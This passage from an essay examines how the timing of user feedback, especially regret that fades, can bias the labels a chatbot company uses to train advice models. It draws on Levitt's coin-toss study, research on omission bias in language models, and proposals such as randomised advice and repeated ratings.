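Suppose first that the company asks for a verdict only when it can see that somebody has followed its advice. The verdicts will then usually be about advice to do something, because a woman who is told to stay and stays does nothing for the company to notice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* used a version of this design. Its browser extension looked for emails on the same topic as an earlier chatbot conversation and asked for a second rating if enough words matched. A woman who applied for a job would get emails about it, but one who dropped the idea probably wouldn't. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss plans people abandon. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues had the same gap for people who bought nothing.

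In this invented example, leaving is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0.7 by the women's own standards, so staying is better by 0.2. Each woman's rating is the value of what she did minus the regret she feels when the company asks. Regret over leaving falls from 0.8 the next day to 0.4 after ten years, and regret over staying falls from 0.48 to 0.35. I chose these numbers so that the difference between the two regrets matches the charges from the museum, 0.32 the next day and 0.05 after ten years.

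| | True value | Rating the next day | Rating after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Staying | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Learned advantage of leaving if the company asks only the women who left | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Learned advantage of leaving if the company asks everybody | −0.2 | −0.52 | −0.25 |

If the company asks only the women who left, no one rates advice to stay, and I assume it counts as zero. When the company asks the next day, leaving scores −0.3, so the chatbot correctly learns to advise staying. When it asks after ten years, leaving scores 0.1, so the chatbot learns to advise leaving, although staying is better for the women.

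This happens because only the ratings of leaving can change. The company never learns whether the women who stayed regret missing their chance or are happy that they stayed. Leaving out their regret doesn't in itself favour leaving, since that regret would have counted against staying. But in this example the women who stayed are mostly content, and the company misses that evidence too. As regret over leaving fades, the score for leaving rises while the score for staying remains at zero.

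The drift towards urging action could occur as long as regret over actions fades, even if it fades no faster than regret over inactions. Gilovich and Medvec believed that it does fade faster. The sorority applicants, for example, felt less regret after three months, with no detectable difference between actions and inactions.

The drift depends on what the company records. In the example of the 100 women, it counted only regrets. If those regrets fade, the count against leaving shrinks, but it can never fall below zero, so leaving can never look better than staying. Ratings can be positive, so they allow leaving to overtake staying. The company could also discard conversations without a rating instead of counting them as zero. The reward model would then have no labels for advice to stay, and its score for that advice would depend on what it had learned from other conversations.

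Asking only the women who left favours leaving for a second reason. Women with good offers are probably more likely to follow advice to leave, while those with poor offers stay and are never asked. The ratings then come from women whom leaving suited, and the chatbot may advise the next woman to leave even if it would not suit her.

If the company asks everybody, the learned advantage of leaving is exactly the true advantage minus the charge at each date, which gives −0.52 the next day and −0.25 after ten years. The chatbot gives the right advice at both dates, and the later labels are closer to the truth. But the early labels led to the wrong advice when the true advantage was 0.2, and the late labels can too when the bonus for acting is large.

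Asking everybody also doesn't make the two groups comparable. Each woman rates only the option she took, so the company learns how those who left feel about leaving and how those who stayed feel about staying. If ambitious women are more likely to leave and harder to satisfy, leaving will get lower ratings at every date. The people who answer after ten years may not be typical of either group.

Finally, the company could ask an open question, such as "Is there anything about your career that you regret?", and treat each answer as evidence against what the person did. People could then mention missed chances the company never knew about. The main problem is that people name regrets without saying how many similar decisions turned out well.

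Suppose 1,000 women ask about leaving, and 900 stay while 100 leave. Of those who stay, 45 (5%) regret it, and of those who leave, 20 (20%) do. If all of them answer the follow-up question, 45 of the 65 regrets (69%) are about staying. A chatbot trained on those regrets would learn to recommend leaving, although the women who left were four times as likely to regret their choice. This error occurs because many more women stayed than left, and it would occur even if the company asked the next day.

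Waiting can add to this error. Among the French adults who could name any regret, inactions made up a larger share of the older regrets than of the recent ones. If people forget old mistakes more readily than missed chances, an open-ended question is affected most, because a regret that doesn't come to mind can't become a label. The company also couldn't connect many of the answers to its advice. If a woman says she regrets not having travelled more, the company learns nothing about whether she should have changed jobs.

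### Models that already lean towards doing nothing

Language models have tendencies of their own before a company adds any late verdicts. The psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that four models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a stronger preference for harm caused by doing nothing over similar harm caused by acting. Their first study gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

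The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may say no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. The article reports that this tendency was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models.

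The researchers found both biases again in a second study with rewritten dilemmas and in a third based on everyday conflicts posted on Reddit, so the results are unlikely to depend on a few unusual stories. However, the studies examined moral judgement, not regret. A model that is reluctant to recommend harming one person to save others may not be equally reluctant to recommend a new job.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured the same bias in more models. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas, so that doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits to be told to go ahead. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that prefers one outcome should have the driver speak up in one version and stay silent in the other.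 A model that has the driver stay silent in both has chosen inaction whether or not the friend kills the deer.

Of the eight models in the main test, Gemma-3-12B chose inaction in both versions of 55% of the dilemmas, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6%. Five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%. In all three families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model showed less of the bias. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1, with 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

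On this measure, 3 of the 13 models leaned the other way, towards acting. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to intervene in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas, far more often than it chose inaction in both. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 also chose to intervene in both versions slightly more often than they chose inaction in both.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model imitating five schools of moral philosophy gave conflicting answers. The eight main models averaged 30% omission bias on these cases, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the cases. Inaction also always corresponds to the answer "no" in this test, so its results can't separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder found both.

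Prompts change the results considerably. When Lee and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the average rate of choosing inaction in both versions fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of intervening in both rose from 6% to 14%. When they asked the models to imagine the opposite default first, the rate of inaction rose to 57%. A company could change how often its chatbot advises people to act by rewording its instructions.

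Nobody has established what causes the lean towards inaction. In their last study, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had tuned as a chatbot was strongly biased towards inaction and "no". The version that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text was not, and neither was Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* concludes that the biases probably come from tuning the models for chatbot use. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect or prevent these biases.

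This evidence comes from one family of models, and tuning a chatbot involves several steps. The biases could come from raters who prefer cautious answers, from training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, or from example conversations that people or other models wrote.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion about cognitive biases in general. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, running each combination three times with different random settings. Across 32 biases, such as framing effects and a preference for the status quo, models that shared pretraining were more similar than models that shared instructions, so the researchers concluded that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

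The two findings may be compatible. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model hidden tendencies, which tuning then brings out or changes. The pretrained Llama could have had such a tendency without showing it in its answers. Their experiment tested training on example instructions but not on people's preferences, so it can't show whether raters' labels add a bias. Lee and colleagues didn't examine training stages and leave the question to future work.

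Raters give early labels before anybody has acted on the advice, so the stronger regret people feel over recent actions can't yet affect how they judge its outcome. If they penalise advice to act, they might be anticipating regret, or judging harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. No study described here has tested whether the date of the labels affects how often a model advises people to act.

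If verdicts given ten years later favoured action more than early ones did, adding them to the training data might partly offset a model's lean towards inaction. A company shouldn't count on this, because the two biases have different causes and there is no reason for them to be the same size. The later verdicts would also push a model that already leans towards acting, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did, further in that direction.

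## Ways to separate the effect of timing from what people prefer

People's later judgments of a decision are harder to interpret because women who left their jobs usually differ in other ways from women who stayed. Researchers can't make the groups comparable by ordering people to resign or stay. The economist Steven Levitt instead offered a coin toss to people who couldn't make up their minds.

### Heads for change

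In January 2013 Levitt opened a website for people struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question from a list, such as whether to quit their job, break up with their partner or dye their hair. They rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least two months.

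In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) analysed 22,511 coin tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job. He surveyed participants two and six months later, and also surveyed a friend or relative if they had named one. Outside raters judged how important each decision was, and Levitt reports results for the ten most important separately.

If the coin had made no difference, about half of the participants would have followed it. After two months, 63% had followed it, and 56% had done so on important decisions. Heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make an important change, at both two and six months.

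People who made an important change were happier at both dates than people who didn't. But they were also younger and less likely to be married, and probably differed in ways that no survey records. Levitt therefore compared everybody who got heads with everybody who got tails, whatever they went on to do, because only chance separated the two groups before the toss. On important decisions, after adjustment for things like age and income, the heads group was about 0.241 points happier after six months on a ten-point scale. The share who had made the change was only 11.2 percentage points higher in the heads group, and Levitt attributes the whole difference in happiness to the people whose decision the coin swayed. Dividing 0.241 by 0.112 gives an effect of 2.15 points for each of them.

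The working paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), covers happiness only. The published version adds people's verdicts on the decision itself, but Levitt asked for those only at two months. At six months he asked instead whether people were better or worse off than when they tossed the coin. These are the results for important decisions:

| Question | Asked after | Gap between people who changed and people who didn't | Estimated effect of changing |
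|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, from 1 to 10 | Two months | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Happiness, from 1 to 10 | Six months | 1.01 | 2.15 |
| Was the decision correct? (0 to 1) | Two months | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Would you decide the same again? (0 to 1) | Two months | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Are you better off than at the toss? (0 to 1) | Six months | 0.15 | 0.41 |

Every estimated effect in the table is statistically significant except the 0.55, which could easily be due to chance. Levitt concludes that people are too cautious about big changes.

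The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The 2.15 estimate has a plausible range of about 0.9 to 3.4. For quitting a job, the six-month estimate is 5.2 points, with a range of about 0.7 to 9.7, but very few people gain five points out of ten by changing jobs. The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics*, and all were willing to use a coin toss to help them make a decision.

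People who had followed the coin, according to a friend, were also more likely to complete the two-month survey (86%, against 81% of those who had gone against it). Levitt estimates that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and 25% to 30% at six months. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to answer if they had got heads, which would have been a bigger problem for the happiness estimates.

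### What the coin shows about follow-ups

Levitt's experiment shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Across all decisions, people who had made a change were 0.45 points happier at two months than people who hadn't. The estimated effect of changing was only 0.04, and Levitt could rule out that the two numbers were the same. Most of the early gap therefore came from differences between people who make changes and people who don't. A chatbot company that compared women who left with women who stayed would likewise credit its advice for differences between women who follow it and women who don't.

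An early follow-up can also mistake a postponed action for an inaction. Before the toss, people put their chance of making the change within two months at 42% on average. Two months later, half of those who got heads and a quarter of those who got tails had made it, or about 38% overall. By six months the shares were roughly 60% and 40%, so about half had changed, though the comparison isn't exact because fewer people answered the second time. If the chatbot's users behaved like this, then out of 100 women it advised to leave their jobs, the company would list 50 as having stayed after two months. About ten of those would have left by the sixth month. A woman who still plans to resign may say at two months that she doesn't regret staying, and the company would record her as content with a decision she hasn't made. It could avoid this by asking whether she has decided to stay or just hasn't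 left yet.

At two months, the people whom the coin pushed into a change were clearly more satisfied with their decision than the people it kept in place, on small decisions as well as large ones. This is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that people regret actions more at first. Levitt didn't repeat the question at six months, so nobody knows whether their satisfaction grew or shrank.

This doesn't disprove early action regret. Two months is a long time compared with the "last few days" that the Chicago museum asked about. People who made a change may also have benefited so much that they were satisfied despite some extra regret over acting. They may have partly blamed the coin for a bad result, but people who stayed put could have done that too.

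People who have been through a painful change may also talk themselves into believing it was right. To check whether those who changed exaggerated their happiness, Levitt compared their ratings with their friends' ratings of them, and the two agreed closely. But he didn't ask the friends about the decision itself, which he says he regrets.

In Levitt's study, people's opinion at two months of whether they had decided correctly was barely correlated with their happiness at six months (0.10) or with whether they then felt better off (0.13). Happiness at two months predicted happiness at six months much better (0.47). These figures include trivial decisions, and Levitt reports somewhat stronger links for important ones. Even so, a company that wants to know how its users' lives are going should ask them about that as well as about the decision.

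### Advice at random

When two pieces of advice score almost equally, a chatbot could pick one at random, as if by a coin flip. The company could later compare everyone who got one with everyone who got the other, whether or not they followed it. This would separate the effect of the advice from differences between people who follow it and people who don't. It would also cover the close decisions, where the time at which labels are collected is most likely to change what the chatbot recommends.

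To estimate the effect of the choice from the effect of the advice, the company has to assume that the advice changes people's later verdicts only by changing what they do. This is doubtful, because a woman who stays after the chatbot told her to leave may regret ignoring the advice as well as staying.

Levitt's study tested this remedy, though with a coin in place of an AI system. The closest trial with a chatbot, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), randomised the topic of conversation instead. It assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or, in the control group, hobbies. Right afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. A company that asked only on the first day would have concluded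 that the advice did harm.

In the same trial, researchers randomised the conversation but not whether people followed the advice. People who said they had followed the chatbot's advice gained more in well-being than people who hadn't. But this difference was at least as large in the hobby group, so good personal advice is unlikely to explain it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes may have been both more inclined to follow advice and more likely to feel better anyway.

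Random advice can do the most harm on the decisions where its results would be most useful. In Levitt's study, a coin toss shifted people's choices on less important decisions by 36 percentage points at two months, but making a change had no detectable effect on their happiness. On important decisions the shift was 11 points, so about nine people had to toss a coin for each one it swayed, and the estimates were imprecise. A company could randomise advice harmlessly on minor decisions, such as whether to dye your hair, but it couldn't assume that regret over a job works the same way. To study important decisions, it would have to put many people's livelihoods at risk. Levitt's participants knew that they were getting a coin toss. Someone who asks a chatbot for its best advice would also have to know, and agree, that it might be choosing at random.

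### Asking the same person more than once

If the company asks one person about the same decision on several dates, all the answers concern the same event, which wasn't true at the museum. Medical researchers already do this. *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* describes a study in which researchers asked women at every interview whether the abortion had been right for them, given their situation. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of regret among women with cancer who face decisions about fertility, notes that some researchers recommend distinguishing immediate from delayed regret.

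Such studies don't always find what the temporal pattern would suggest. Men with early prostate cancer can choose surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and treat it only if it grows. Treatment looks like the action here. Hurwitz, Cullen and colleagues followed such patients over time in *Longitudinal regret after treatment for low- and intermediate-risk prostate cancer*. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* summarises their results, reporting that the share of men with regret rose among those who had radiotherapy and fell among those under surveillance. It also cites a breast cancer study in which regret stayed fairly stable.

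These men may have learned something, since side effects can appear long after radiotherapy. The follow-ups show that their verdicts changed, but not whether new knowledge or a change of feeling caused it. The men also chose their own treatment. Medical Xpress (2021) reports another study, of 2,072 men, in which 16% of those who had surgery regretted their treatment five years after diagnosis, against 7% of those under surveillance. A table in AUANews' *Making the Right Choice* gives the odds of regret after surgery as 2.4 times those under surveillance in one analysis and 1.7 times in another, where the difference is only borderline. Because the result depends this much on what the researchers adjust for, asking people repeatedly is no substitute for assigning them at random.

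Repeated questions also rely on people using the same standard each time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether standards change using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters, so changes in who voted weren't the main reason. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

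If the woman rates the chatbot's advice lower after six months than on the first day, she may expect more of chatbots by then. Chen and colleagues propose having people judge the same pairs of answers in every period and subtracting the drift in those judgements. When they tested this by estimating each month's drift from other models' pairs, the average rise in "both are bad" votes for a model fell from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

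Nobody in the studies here has applied this method to regret, but the company could try it. At each follow-up, it could ask the woman to rate both the advice she received and an old piece of advice given to a stranger. If her rating of the stranger's advice falls by 0.3 and her rating of her own falls by 0.5, only 0.2 of the drop is specific to her own case, assuming her standards change equally for both. The comparison corrects for her becoming harsher in general, but not for a change in how she feels about having acted.

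Repeated surveys also get fewer answers over time. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the experiment ended before some people's second survey was due. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, but only for two to three weeks. The questions may also change people, as the repeated surveys in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* changed one participant. Another proposal is for the company to measure this effect by sending the early question to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves' later answers.

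### Asking about the other option, and showing it

Doctors often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* describes its use with people who had weight-loss surgery to qualify for a kidney transplant. They responded to five statements about their decision: that it was right, that they regret it, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Each answer scores from 0 (least regret) to 100 (most regret), and the final score is the average. A final score of 1 to 25 counts as mild regret, and anything higher counts as moderate to strong.

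All five statements are about the option the person chose. Suppose the woman who stayed in her job mildly approves of her decision on every statement, and so scores 25. Five years later she is neutral on all of them and scores 50. Her score would be the same whether her job had become worse or she had begun to imagine the other one as wonderful.

Also asking her at each date to rate both staying and leaving would distinguish the cases. Suppose she first rates staying at 6 out of 10 and guesses that leaving would have been a 5. If she later answers 6 and 8, only her picture of the job she turned down has improved. If she answers 3 and 5, her own job has got worse. The company would probably want to learn from the drop in her rating of her own job and be wary of the rise in her rating of the other one.

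This assumes that people can keep the two ratings separate, but a woman in a bad mood about her job may rate the alternative higher without noticing. Petrova and colleagues have tried paired questions with real people, but only about regret over bets that lasted a few seconds. The question also reminds people of the option they didn't choose, which brings up some regret they might not otherwise have felt.

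If the outcome of the forgone option is known, the company could also show it to a random half of the users it follows up with on the same date. Both halves have had equally long to get used to their decision, so any difference between their verdicts comes from the information. Feiler and Müller-Trede tried something close to this in their hiring game, and the players who got the extra information felt less regret. This information is easy to get for shares or televisions, but for jobs the company would have to use the experience of other women who took similar offers and assume that hers would have been like theirs.

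Showing people what they missed is also an intervention. Some will learn that they chose badly when they can no longer do anything about it. And if users know the information is coming, they may choose differently, as people in the feedback experiments did.

### Asking how strongly

The answer to the museum's question, which of two regrets is greater, can change for opposite reasons. Suppose a woman rates an action regret at 6 and an inaction regret at 4. If the action regret fades to 3, the inaction regret becomes the greater one. The same happens if the action regret stays at 6 and the inaction regret grows to 7. In the first case she has largely got over her mistake, and in the second she is getting more unhappy. An easy way to tell these cases apart is to ask people to rate the intensity of each regret at each date.

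Interviewers in the abortion study asked women whether the decision was right and, separately, how much they had felt relief, happiness, regret, guilt, sadness and anger about it over the past week. Women rated each emotion from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The interviewers also asked how often they thought about the pregnancy or the abortion. A woman could therefore report a good deal of sadness and still say that she had decided correctly, which a single question about regret would not reveal.

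This remedy depends on a 3 meaning the same thing in year one and year five, and the Arena voters are a reason to doubt that it does. More people also drop out of longer surveys. But of all the remedies, this one takes a company the least extra work, because the company already has to write the question.

### Which date should count

Suppose the company gives advice at random, everyone answers at every date, and an experiment with revealed outcomes shows how much of the change in verdicts comes from new knowledge. In the model of delay's illustrative figures, the learned advantage of leaving rose by 0.27, from −0.12 to 0.15. If new knowledge accounts for 0.10 of that rise, the penalty on actions must have fallen by the other 0.17.

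The company still doesn't know how biased the verdicts were for or against acting at either date. If the late verdicts are unbiased, leaving is better by 0.15. If the early verdicts are unbiased, the true advantage of leaving was −0.12 on the first day, the new knowledge raises it to −0.02, and staying is slightly better. Both accounts fit every answer the women gave. To choose between them, somebody has to decide at which date people judge actions and inactions evenly, and no survey contains that information.

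*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* uses a browser extension to record both ratings and deliberately leaves open which one is the "correct" preference. A company that trains a model can't leave this open, because it has to give each label some weight.

One reasonable rule is to use the woman's last verdict, which she gives after seeing how things turned out, but by then she may no longer have to live with the consequences. Another is to average her verdicts over the years, which counts every period of her life, including the weeks of panic after she resigned that she might later prefer to ignore. The company could also ask her beforehand whether to go by her opinion next month or her opinion at sixty. That respects her wishes, but she would be choosing when she knows the least about how things will turn out. Whichever rule the company adopts, it should store the date with each label so that others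 can apply a different rule to the same answers.
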